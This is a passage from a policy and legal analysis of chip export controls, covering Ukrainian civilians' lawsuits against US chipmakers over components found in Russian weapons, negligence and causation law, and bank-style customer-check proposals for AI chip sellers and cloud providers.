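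The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose on-site audits instead of location signals from the chips, so the law might not lead to electronic tracking. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the bill as Cotton introduced it would also make exporters report credible evidence of diversion. This reporting duty could matter as much as the tracking technology. Nvidia presents Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify their chips' locations for BIS audits, but US law does not generally oblige Nvidia to tell BIS when it learns that chips are missing.

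## Should chipmakers pay when their parts are found in weapons?

A seller whose chips are diverted normally has to answer only to the government, which can fine or prosecute it. In December 2025, lawyers for Ukrainian civilians sued four US companies, three chipmakers and a distributor, over deaths and injuries from Russian missiles and drones, arguing that the companies had been careless about who ended up with their products. The parts at issue are mostly ordinary electronic components, many of them costing a few dollars or less. But the suits raise the question of whether a seller owes anything to strangers harmed by a diverted chip, which matters for AI chips too.

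### What the wreckage shows

Ukraine's military intelligence service takes apart captured and crashed weapons and publishes its findings in an online database. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the database held 6,377 records of foreign components and 214 entries for weapons on 13 November 2026. Independent groups do similar work, including Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation whose investigators photograph the markings on parts.

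In 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, counted 450 kinds of foreign-made component in 27 Russian weapons and other military systems. US companies had made 318 of them, or 71%, and Texas Instruments and Analog Devices together accounted for nearly a quarter of the total. The share varies by weapon. According to TechRadar's *Ukrainian intelligence exposes 35 firms*, Ukrainian intelligence attributed 63 of 140 components in the newer Iskander-1000 ballistic missile to 35 companies, including AMD and Micron. Hunterbrook's *How Western Tech Powers Russia’s War Against Ukrainian Civilians* found Intel and Texas Instruments electronics in the targeting, navigation and communications systems of Russian guided weapons.

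A marking usually shows who made a chip, which model it is and roughly when its batch was made, but not who sold it. The chip may have gone to Russia legally before the United States tightened its controls in 2022. A broker in Hong Kong may have bought it from another broker, or someone may have pulled it out of a household appliance. Counterfeiters also print well-known names on other companies' chips.

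A chip's production date can rule out old stock, but it does not identify the distributor. A Geran-4 attack drone shot down over the Kyiv region contained US chips dated March 2026, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). If the dates are genuine, somebody got those chips to Russia within about eight months of their manufacture, long after such shipments became illegal.

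### The Senate's questions about distributors

In 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined how products from Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices kept reaching Russia. The subcommittee can demand documents and testimony but cannot punish anyone. Its majority staff reported in September that the four companies had done too little to audit their distributors' export controls and had been inconsistent in tracing parts found in weapons. The companies said they had stopped selling to Russia, complied with the law and opposed the military use of their products.

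To trace a chip, the manufacturer reads the batch code and looks up which distributors received chips from that batch. It then asks each distributor who bought them. A batch can contain thousands of chips and go to several distributors, and fire may have destroyed part of the code, so the manufacturer often can't identify the buyer. When it can, it can have that buyer's supply cut off. But as with an audit, what the manufacturer learns may be used against it later, so a company worried about liability has a reason to trace less thoroughly.

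The staff's findings are not a court judgment, and poor auditing does not by itself violate US export law. The report was still useful to the Ukrainians' lawyers, who needed evidence that the companies could reasonably have done more.

### The suits in Dallas

The Ukrainians filed five suits in a state court in Dallas County against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and Mouser Electronics, a distributor based in nearby Mansfield. Analog Devices is not a defendant. The suits concern attacks on playgrounds, a children's hospital and a school dormitory, according to *TI, Tech Firms Want Ukrainian Lawsuit Dismissed* (Curriden, 2026).

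The plaintiffs say the companies sold to third parties that they knew, or should have known, were supplying the Russian army. According to the complaint, quoted by The Texas Lawbook, government agencies, investigators and journalists had given the companies "extensive notice" of the diversion. B4Ukraine's *Lawsuit filed on behalf of Ukrainians killed and injured* quotes a stronger accusation from one of the suits, that the companies showed "willful ignorance". The plaintiffs could win without proving willful ignorance, because their main claim is negligence, which requires only that a company failed to take reasonable care. Negligence is much easier to prove than knowledge under the EAR, since an honest failure to ask obvious questions could be enough.

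The companies moved the cases to federal court within hours. In February 2026 the plaintiffs stopped resisting the move, as Curriden (2026) reports in *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*. One of their lawyers, Mikal Watts, said they had learned that the US government had told Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments that their practices did not follow export law, but he declined to give details. If the government did say this, it would be good evidence that the companies were careless, but not that their carelessness put a chip into any particular missile.

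On 1 July 2026 Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the case. The plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that the companies' conduct caused their injuries, according to Curriden's *Judge* (2026). But he rejected the companies' broader argument that federal law bars all such suits. Because he dismissed the case on the pleadings, no court has decided whether the companies vetted their distributors properly.

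The companies had also argued that the plaintiffs sued too late. Texas allows two years and the suit was filed in December 2025, so the argument applies only to claims over attacks before December 2023. The plaintiffs replied that the war had suspended the deadline and that they could not have learned of the companies' conduct before September 2024, when the Senate report came out.

### What a seller owes to strangers

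A court decides whether a company had a duty to be careful towards the person who was hurt before it considers whether the company was careless. A chipmaker has no contract with a patient in a Kyiv hospital and does not know who they are. Texas courts decide whether a duty exists by weighing how likely and foreseeable the injury was against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct and the burden of preventing the harm. They generally do not require people to protect others from a third party's crimes.

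The plaintiffs' best argument is that the harm was foreseeable. By 2024 any large chipmaker knew that Russia was firing weapons with Western parts in them at cities. But a manufacturer that sells billions of chips can know that some will end up in weapons without knowing which orders those chips are in. It cannot act on that general knowledge without turning away many honest customers.

New York's highest court rejected a similar claim against gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Relatives of shooting victims argued that the manufacturers should have been more careful about how they distributed handguns. The court found no such duty, partly because the plaintiffs had not shown that particular dealers supplied a disproportionate share of illegal guns. The decision does not bind a court in Texas, but it suggests that a case against a chipmaker would be stronger with evidence that the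 company kept supplying a distributor after learning that the distributor's customers were sending chips to Russia.

The plaintiffs must also show what reasonable care would have involved. Their lawyer, Robert Julian, told the judge that federal law requires sellers to know their customers and look for red flags, according to Curriden's *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits* (2026). When the judge asked how a court would know what ordinary care is, Julian said it would know from "expert testimony and common sense."

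Julian's account of federal law is too broad, because the duty to investigate normally begins only when there is a red flag. The plaintiffs could point to specific red flags, such as buyers whom BIS had named in its letters, or persuade a jury that a careful company would do more than BIS demands. But the second argument would let juries hold exporters to a standard that BIS has chosen not to set.

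### Linking a careless sale to a particular attack

The plaintiffs lost on cause in fact. Under Texas law, this requires that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the injury and that the injury would not have happened without it.

The Texas Supreme Court applied this test in *Doe v. Boys Clubs of Greater Dallas* (1995), where a club had not checked the criminal record of a volunteer who abused children. The families still lost, because a check would have turned up only drink-driving convictions, which gave no warning of the abuse. Under the same test, a victim suing a chip company would have to show that the checks it skipped would have exposed the buyer.

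A Ukrainian victim therefore has to show four things: (1) the weapon contained the defendant's chip; (2) the chip reached Russia through a sale that the defendant should have prevented, rather than, for example, a lawful sale before 2022; (3) a reasonable check would have stopped that sale; and (4) Russia would not simply have used another chip and fired the same missile. The companies disputed the first two directly, saying that the plaintiffs had not identified the chips in the weapons that hurt them or linked Russia's acquisition of those chips to any export violation.

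Each uncertain step between a company's vetting and an injury weakens the plaintiff's case. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators are certain a missile contained a Texas Instruments chip. There is a 60% chance that the chip came through a recent sale by one of the company's distributors, a 50% chance that a proper check would have stopped that sale, and a 30% chance that Russia could not have found a substitute. The chance that better vetting would have prevented the injury is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 9%. When plaintiffs first file, they only need to allege facts that make their case plausible, but at trial they need to show a chance above 50%. A case can therefore fail even if the company's vetting was poor.

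Some of the missing facts are in the companies' own records. Plaintiffs can normally demand those records only after their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, and the court dismissed this complaint because it lacked such facts. Ukrainian investigators could help by recovering a chip with a legible batch code from the site of a particular attack, but they would still need the manufacturer's cooperation or a court order to learn who bought it.

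Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules when victims could not identify whose product harmed them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let a woman whose mother had taken the drug DES during pregnancy sue several manufacturers, each potentially liable in proportion to its market share. The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt collective liability in an asbestos case, *Gaulding v. Celotex* (1989). Market-share liability also fits chips poorly. The DES makers sold much the same drug, whereas a missile contains many different chips, and a company's share of the chip market is a poor guide to how well it screened its distributors.

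If the plaintiffs could establish cause in fact, they would still have to address the crimes committed between the sale and the injury. Several traders may have lied about the chip's destination, a factory built it into a missile, and a Russian crew fired the missile at a hospital. Such crimes do not always relieve the original defendant of liability. In *Nixon v. Mr. Property Management* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court allowed a suit against the managers of a building after a man dragged a girl into an unlocked vacant apartment and raped her. A city ordinance required owners to secure vacant buildings, and a crime of this kind was a foreseeable result of not doing so. The Ukrainians could similarly argue that export controls exist to keep chips out of enemy weapons. But the managers controlled the apartment where the crime took place, while a chipmaker does not control the missile or, usually,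 the sale that supplied its chip.

### Whether federal law blocks the claims

The companies also argued that federal export law pre-empts, or overrides, Texas negligence law here. Export controls are part of foreign policy. If every state's juries could decide how carefully a company must screen buyers in Turkey, exporters might face 50 standards, and the president would have less control over how harshly the country treats a trading partner. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). It struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions.

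The plaintiffs replied that they were applying an ordinary duty of care, not making foreign policy. They also relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which says that it does not limit "other administrative or judicial remedies" for violations. The companies had pointed out that the export laws give private people no right to sue. Both points can be true, because a victim cannot sue for a breach of the EAR as such, but the Act may leave state negligence law unaffected.

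Judge Fitzwater agreed with the plaintiffs that federal law does not pre-empt their claims. His ruling does not bind other judges, and an appeals court could disagree. Still, chip sellers can no longer assume that federal export law protects them from negligence suits.

### How the Supreme Court treats suppliers

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the company in two recent cases about when a company is responsible for knowingly helping someone else's wrongdoing.

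*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a US terrorism law for letting the group use their platforms. The US Supreme Court held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. The companies knew that Islamic State was among their billions of users, but they had treated it like everyone else and had no particular connection with the attack. The Court left open the possibility that selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group could count as aiding and abetting.

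Lower courts have applied this strictly. In July 2025 a federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of claims that three global banks had indirectly funded attacks in Afghanistan, according to JURIST's *US federal court upholds dismissal of terror victims’ claims against global banks* (2025). Victims suing Lafarge, a French cement maker that had paid Islamic State in Syria to protect its business, also struggled. A court held that knowing the payments might benefit terrorists was not the same as intending terrorism, according to the law firm Freshfields. Lafarge had, however, pleaded guilty to US criminal charges over the payments in 2022.

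*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the chip trade because it concerned manufacturers that sell through distributors. Mexico accused US gun makers of aiding illegal sales by dealers who supplied traffickers to the drug cartels. It said the makers knew that some dealers were breaking the law and did not impose controls on them. The Court found this insufficient because failing to police independent dealers was not participation in their crimes. Mexico had also not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted, and most of the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not directly to dealers.

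A chipmaker that does not audit its distributors would have a strong defence to an aiding-and-abetting claim under either decision. That defence would be weaker if the chipmaker kept supplying a distributor after a BIS letter had warned that the distributor's customer was sending the same chips to Russia. The Court has also said that failing to act rarely counts as aiding unless the law separately requires action. So if Congress required sellers to investigate large buyers, that might make it easier for victims to sue sellers and for BIS to penalise them.

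Neither decision settles the Texas case, because a company can be negligent without knowingly helping a wrongdoer. A 2005 federal law also protects gun makers from most suits over criminals' use of their guns, and Mexico argued aiding and abetting to fit an exception to that law. Congress has passed no similar law for chipmakers.

More suits are likely to test these limits. In August 2026 Ukrainian civilians sued Ubiquiti, a New York networking company, in Manhattan, alleging that its long-range wireless equipment supported Russian drone operations (TechRadar's *US lawsuit accuses Ubiquiti of 'helping' Russian drones against civilians in Ukraine*). The law firm Littler thinks similar cases may follow (*Corporate Human Rights Liability in U.S. Courts Over Russia's Drone War*). A complete wireless device should be easier to identify and trace than one chip among dozens on a circuit board.

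### Would lawsuits make sellers more careful?

The case for liability is that it would make chipmakers pay for harm they now leave to others. Suppose a chip sells for $2, and one in ten million ends up causing $10 million of injury. The expected harm is $1 per chip. If better vetting costs 10 cents a chip and halves the risk, it prevents 50 cents of harm and is worth buying. But if victims have only a 1% chance of collecting, the company's expected liability is one cent a chip, and the vetting saves it half a cent, so a company that thinks only about money would not pay for it.

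Government fines may not be enough. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, an average of less than $1 million each, according to YAC News. *Ukrainians sue US chip firms for powering Russian drones, missiles* (Belanger, 2025) reports that the Ukrainians also asked for exemplary damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Private lawyers can bring a case when officials lack the staff or the will, and can make companies hand over internal records that might otherwise stay secret.

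Negligence liability would also reduce the advantage that the EAR can give a seller that asks few questions, because failing to collect information about customers may itself be negligent.

The plaintiffs' lawyers compared the chip companies with firms that ignored red flags in the sale of opioids. Three large US drug distributors agreed, in a settlement that took effect in 2022, to pay up to $21 billion and help set up a clearing house that combines data on their shipments. A similar system for chips could show when one buyer was placing suspicious orders with several sellers. But the opioid plaintiffs had two advantages that the individual Ukrainians suing the chip companies lack. The drug distributors already had a federal duty to report suspicious orders, and states and local governments brought many of the claims.

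The companies say that holding them liable for a foreign army's attacks would be essentially unprecedented. There are also practical arguments against liability. A manufacturer facing very large claims over two-dollar chips might stop supplying small customers in Central Asia or Turkey instead of checking them, since checking could cost more than the sale earns. Liability could also discourage the tracing that the Senate staff wanted, because victims have to trace a chip through the company's records, and poor records could make a company harder to sue.

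On the evidence so far, ordinary negligence suits look like a weak deterrent. They might work better if the law required manufacturers to keep batch records for several years and to trace parts when investigators asked. If a company failed to keep those records, a court could also presume that its carelessness had contributed to the injury. That would remove the incentive to keep bad records, though the victim would still have to show that the company's chip was in the weapon.

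### From two-dollar chips to AI servers

Nvidia products have also turned up in Russian weapons, but not the AI chips at the centre of the dispute with China. According to Jackson, nine of the 6,377 records in Ukraine's database name Nvidia. Most of the nine concern Jetson modules, which are small computers for robots and other machines and are far less powerful than the processors covered by the AI chip controls.

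A Jetson module could make causation easier to argue, because Russia would have fewer substitutes for it than for a simple voltage regulator. Ukrainian officials linked one of Russia's Molniya drones to an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. Nvidia confirmed that modules photographed in recovered drones were Jetson Orins, and investigators concluded that the drones they examined made the final targeting decision without human approval. A claim could still fail because of how the module reached Russia. Russia's V2U drone uses a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop containing a Jetson module, so Nvidia may have supplied a lawful electronics business that did not tell it where the finished product would go.

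Diverted AI servers are much easier to trace than loose chips, but it is harder to say whom they have injured.

| What a victim would have to show | Ordinary chip in a missile | AI server diverted to China |
|---|---|---|
| Whose product it was | Usually the marking, if it is legible and genuine | Serial numbers on the server and its processors |
| Who first bought it | Often one of many distributors or their customers | Normally in the server maker's sales records |
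| That a better check would have stopped the sale | Hard for a small order that looks like thousands of others | Easier if the buyer lacked the power or money for a large order |
| That it led to an injury | The chip was in the weapon that struck the victim | The server helped train or run a model that somebody later used to cause harm |

A server maker can reasonably spend several thousand dollars checking an order worth millions, which answers the objection that vetting costs too much. Its records may also identify the sale from which the chips were diverted. In these respects, a court could expect more of Supermicro or Nvidia than of a company selling voltage regulators.

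Diverted AI chips would be hard to link to an injury. Suppose the Chinese military used a model to plan an attack. A victim would have to show that the developers trained or ran the model on diverted servers and could not have managed with other hardware. Company-1, the buyer in the Supermicro case, bought roughly 8,000 servers, or 64,000 processors, and not all of them may have gone to China. In six months, BIS approved the export of almost 14 times as many AI chips to Chinese companies. Developers can also rent computing power abroad or use Chinese chips.

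AI chip controls are meant mainly to prevent harm to US national security, which private persons cannot easily claim as harm to themselves. BIS can fine a seller for an unlicensed export without showing that anyone was hurt. Among private plaintiffs, investors probably have a better chance than victims. If a company told investors that nobody was diverting its chips while its managers knew otherwise, and the share price fell when the truth came out, they could sue over the loss without tracing any server to a weapon.

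## Would rules like those for banks and mineral buyers work for AI chips?

Lawsuits and fines come after the damage is done. Banks must check their customers in advance, even when nothing looks wrong, and many manufacturers must ask where certain metals in their products came from. Some researchers and lawmakers want similar duties for companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power. The rules for banks and manufacturers have been in force long enough to judge, and in several respects they have worked poorly.

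### What US banks have to do

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires banks to run a programme against money laundering, which means disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income. If a new company that trades in servers wants to open an account, the bank must first establish that the company exists by collecting its name, address and tax number and checking them against documents or databases. It must then identify the beneficial owners, meaning each person who owns at least 25% of the company and one person who controls it.

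The bank then rates the customer's risk. A dentist's practice would normally rate low, while a new trading company that expects large payments from abroad would rate higher and face more questions. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. If a company said it would supply schools in Texas but receives $5 million from Hong Kong, the bank's software should flag the payment and an analyst should investigate.

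A bank that knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime must send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. It usually has 30 days to file. The law protects the bank if the customer sues over the report, and forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. Someone independent of the compliance staff must regularly test the bank's compliance programme, and government examiners review it.

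A bank can break the law by running a poor compliance programme, even if nobody can prove it knew about a particular crime. But a chip seller that skips its checks has usually done nothing illegal unless a chip goes somewhere it should not.

### What failure cost TD Bank

In October 2024 TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme and to conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay about $3 billion in all. According to the Justice Department, three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. From January 2018 to April 2024 the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion.

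Some staff could see what was happening. One customer moved more than $470 million, much of it in cash, and gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. One branch manager wrote to another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." Regulators and the bank's own auditors had warned for years about the monitoring, but executives kept the compliance budget flat while profits grew.

The penalties came to more than four times the $670 million. By comparison, the maximum civil penalty for diverting most AI servers is twice the value of the sale. A regulator also barred the bank's US retail business from growing beyond $434 billion in assets, and the bank had to accept outside monitors.

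If chip sellers had to run a similar programme, an examiner could tell from a server maker's files that it had skipped a check, without having to locate any missing servers.

### Do the bank rules reduce crime?

The best-known estimate, from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances. *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the underlying figures: authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or roughly $100 for every dollar intercepted.

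Pol warned that the data were "poorly validated" and that his findings could not be definitive. Criminals hide their income, so the $3 trillion is very uncertain. Recovered money is also only one measure of success. It leaves out a drug dealer who spends the profits but goes to prison because of bank records, and anyone the rules deterred. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, found that European officials disagreed about the goal. Some wanted to confiscate criminal assets, while others wanted to fight drug crime or tax evasion, or simply to comply with international standards. Crime statistics are also an imperfect measure, because better detection can increase recorded crime, as the Florence School of Banking and Finance points out.

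These objections weaken Pol's number more than his conclusion. In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, Nazzari and Reuter (2025) reviewed the evidence and found no sign that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the US system expensive and apparently far from effective, though they too say its effect is hard to measure.

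Nazzari and Reuter did find that anti-money-laundering rules help investigators. In the United States, suspicious activity reports often add details to a case or corroborate other evidence, according to a summary in Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Regulators have fined nearly every large US and west European bank for violations, but the blog reports that these fines have, if anything, raised share prices. Launderers can be profitable customers, so banks face much the same conflict between revenue and compliance as chip sellers.

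Banks' compliance has depended heavily on enforcement. US regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also led customers to hide their transactions better.

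Banks may now report too much, because they risk a penalty for missing a suspicious payment and lose little by reporting an innocent one. They and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. FinCEN planned to have 350 staff the following year, according to Egan and Heim, or about 13,000 reports per person. Police and prosecutors search the reports too, but many must go unread.

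### Customers whom banks turn away

Banks also protect themselves by refusing whole groups of customers, which is known as de-risking. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2018 that an estimated 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts because of money laundering risk. Poor countries suffer most from de-risking. South Sudan, for example, has struggled to get international finance because it cannot meet global anti-money-laundering standards.

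Export controls may add to the problem. A lawyer quoted in Global Trade Review's *US puts banks in crosshairs of export control regime* says that "bankers are not engineers" and cannot easily tell which goods have military uses. A bank with little business in a risky country may find it simplest to leave.

Chip sellers could be even quicker than banks to drop customers. A bank loses income when it closes a profitable account, but a chipmaker with more orders than chips can sell the same chip to someone else. Nvidia has already dropped many neoclouds through its approved-buyer list, although no law requires it to vet them this strictly. If a new law punished sellers for every diverted chip but not for refusing honest buyers, small companies in Malaysia could lose access altogether. The law could reduce this risk by judging sellers on the quality of their checks and requiring them to tell rejected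 buyers what evidence was missing.

### The shrinking record of who owns companies

Customer checks depend on being able to find a company's owners, and the United States has recently made this harder. The Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2021, was supposed to give the government a register of the people who own or control most small companies. On 11 August 2026, FinCEN permanently ended the reporting requirement for US companies and said it would delete what US persons had already reported. An earlier, temporary exemption had left about 20,000 foreign companies under the rule, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Randall (2026) puts the share of companies now exempt at 99.9% in *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn*.

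Banks still have to identify a company's owners when it first opens an account. But FinCEN has dropped the general duty to update or verify this information later, according to KJK's *Navigating KYC and AML Compliance After FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Updates* (2026). On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would make this change permanent while strengthening customer checks in other ways, Newsroom America reports.

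The register would not have solved the chip sellers' problem, because they never had access to it and a Malaysian company did not have to report its owners unless it registered to do business in a US state. But some smugglers have bought servers through American front companies, and investigators can no longer look up the owners of those companies in the register. A company formed in California, for example, is exempt from reporting even if its owners are Chinese.

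### How manufacturers check for conflict minerals

Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires companies that use tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold to disclose where the metals came from. Electronics makers use these metals in capacitors, solder and other parts, and armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo take money from their mining and trade. Congress hoped that disclosure would lead companies to stop financing the groups. Nvidia and Dell are among the companies that file reports under the law.

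A company whose products need any of the four metals must first carry out a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by sending its suppliers a questionnaire. If the answers suggest that the metals may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, and not from scrap, the company must investigate further. Most use a method from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It has five steps:

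1. set up management systems for the task;
2. identify the risks in the supply chain;
3. plan and carry out a response to them;
4. have independent auditors check the smelters and refiners;
5. report on the work every year.

The fourth step makes auditing practical by focusing on smelters. A phone maker may have a thousand suppliers and be unable to tell which mine produced the tin in a circuit board. But nearly all ore passes through a limited number of smelters, so an auditor can examine a smelter's purchases on behalf of every company further down the chain. Manufacturers then compare their suppliers' smelters with a list of those that passed. An estimated 79% of the companies that reported in 2023 used data from such audits, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024).

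In 2023, 62% of the companies that went on to a full investigation still could not determine where their metals came from. The figure was 67% in 2015, according to GAO (2016), and 53% in 2022, according to the previous year's edition of GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. These estimates come from samples with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, so they show no clear improvement in eight years. Only 15% of the companies that investigated in 2023 could say whether their metals had benefited armed groups, and all of those companies said the metals had not.

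Suppliers often answered the questionnaires badly or not at all. Some smelters left the audit programmes, arguing that many of their own customers did not have to report to the US government. Others treated their source countries as a trade secret, much as chip distributors keep their customers' names from their suppliers.

Companies also faced little risk of punishment. They must report buying minerals that financed a war, but there is no penalty for buying them, according to Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. A court struck down the requirement to state that a product had "not been found to be" conflict free, because it violated free speech. In 2017 staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which runs the scheme, said they would not recommend action against companies that left out their due diligence. That policy still applied in 2026,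 according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Of 1,017 companies that filed in 2023, seven included an independent audit of their work.

### What happened in Congo

GAO compared violence from 2004 to 2022 in the parts of eastern Congo most exposed to the law with violence in less exposed parts. It found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence. Violence spread around small gold mines. In the average exposed territory with such mines, the likelihood of a violent event in a given month rose by 43% to 95% compared with the years before the law. GAO suggests that armed groups turned to gold partly because it is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three metals.

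Other researchers found similar harm. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim concluded in 2017 that in its first years the law made armed groups more likely to loot and attack civilians, perhaps to replace lost income. Jeffrey Bloem estimated in 2023 that it roughly doubled the probability of conflict through 2016. He also found evidence that employment at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42% to 51%, which may have pushed some miners into armed groups.

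It is hard to know how much of this the US law caused. Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010, two months after the law passed, and GAO counted those provinces among the most exposed. The SEC disputed some of GAO's methods, and GAO says the adjustments it made did not materially change the findings. The conflict also has other causes, including Rwanda's support for a rebel group, and experts told GAO they would not expect a disclosure rule to end it.

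The law did make companies more aware of their supply chains and encouraged schemes that tag sacks of ore at approved mines. In a 2020 study, households near mines with these schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers, though they did not feel safer. But the campaign group Global Witness reported in 2022 that the largest scheme had let ore from unapproved mines, some of them controlled by armed groups, pass as ore from approved ones.

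Chip smugglers could react to stricter checks as the armed groups did, by switching to whatever is hardest to trace. If sellers watched only large orders of the newest servers, smugglers might buy older chips in small lots, or cards sold without servers.

### How the three trades differ

| | Banks | Users of conflict minerals | AI chip sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sellers or reporting companies | Thousands of banks, plus other financial businesses | 1,017 companies filed in 2023; far fewer smelters | A few chipmakers and large server makers, but many resellers |
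| Traceability of the item | Good for transfers between accounts, poor for cash | Poor once a smelter has mixed the ore; worst for gold | Good, because servers and chips have serial numbers |
| Who sees the end user | The customer's bank, while the money is in the account | Not the issue: the rule asks where the metal came from | The data centre or cloud company; the seller only if it checks |
| Reporting channel | Compulsory confidential reports to FinCEN, with legal protection | Yearly public reports to the SEC | Mostly voluntary tips to BIS, plus licence applications |
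| Supervisor | Bank examiners and FinCEN | The SEC, with private auditors at smelters | BIS, which does not routinely examine sellers' programmes |
| Penalty | Large fines, prosecution and limits on growth, even for a poor programme alone | None for buying the minerals; little enforcement of weak reports | Up to twice the sale, prison or loss of export privileges, but normally only after a violation |

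AI chips look easier to supervise than money or minerals in two ways. A few companies make or assemble most of them, and each chip can be individually identified throughout its life. But sellers cannot see what happens to the chips after delivery. A bank can watch a suspicious account for months and then freeze it, but a server maker cannot recall a server once it is in Shenzhen.

### Proposals for computing power

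Egan and Heim aimed their 2023 proposal mainly at cloud companies because they rent out chips and can cut a customer off. They wanted the US government to make cloud companies identify their largest customers and those customers' owners, ask what the computing power was for, watch for changes, keep records and report high-risk cases. Signs of high risk would include money from an unclear source, directors with links to a country of concern, and unusually large orders. They left open whether to include companies that sell the hardware.

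The duties would begin at a threshold of total computation, which a cloud company can calculate from its bills without looking at the customer's data:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds.

The suggested starting threshold was about the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Outsiders estimate that this took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A cloud company with 1,000 eight-chip H200 servers has 8,000 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer using all of them at 40% of peak would reach the threshold in about 73 days.

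A customer could avoid the checks by splitting the work among several companies. If it rented 2,000 chips from each of four companies for the same 73 days, each company would see only a quarter of the total. Splitting the work is easy for a set of smaller experiments but technically awkward for a single training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly. Bank customers similarly broke up cash deposits to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, until Congress made this a crime. Egan and Heim want cloud companies to share information so that they can catch customers who split their work.

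A threshold also becomes outdated as developers find ways to train equally good models with less computation, so Egan and Heim would review it regularly. BIS has since chosen a much lower threshold, equivalent to about 760 H200s, for its November 2026 control on remote access. Those chips would need around two years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took.

In January 2024, the Biden administration's Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report certain large training runs. Nover's *Banking rules are coming to AI* described the proposal as extending to AI companies the rules most commonly applied to banks. Commerce had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

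Parts of this approach survive in individual deals and licences. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have made customer checks a condition of getting more computing power. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration has imposed many of the same requirements case by case, for example by promising "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chips bound for the Middle East. A licence condition is easier to tailor than a general law, but it binds only companies that need a licence, and outsiders may never learn its terms.

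In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. According to Morrison Foerster, the bill would expressly extend export controls to foreigners who use chips over the internet when this poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access, though it would not by itself create a bank-style programme. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act of 2025, would pay informants a share of the fines that BIS collects, modelled on the rewards that US law offers to people who report financial crime. That could help in a case like Supermicro's, where insiders allegedly deceived the compliance staff.

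### Which duties would suit chip sellers

The most useful bank rule to borrow is probably the requirement for a compliance programme that is independently tested. Chipmakers and server makers above a certain size would have to establish who owns a large buyer, where the machines will go and who is paying. Outside testers could pick past orders at random and examine the evidence, including who released any shipment that compliance staff had held. BIS would need examiners, but far fewer than bank regulators do. TD Bank's controls failed even though it had auditors and examiners, so the tests would achieve little unless BIS punished companies that ignored the results.

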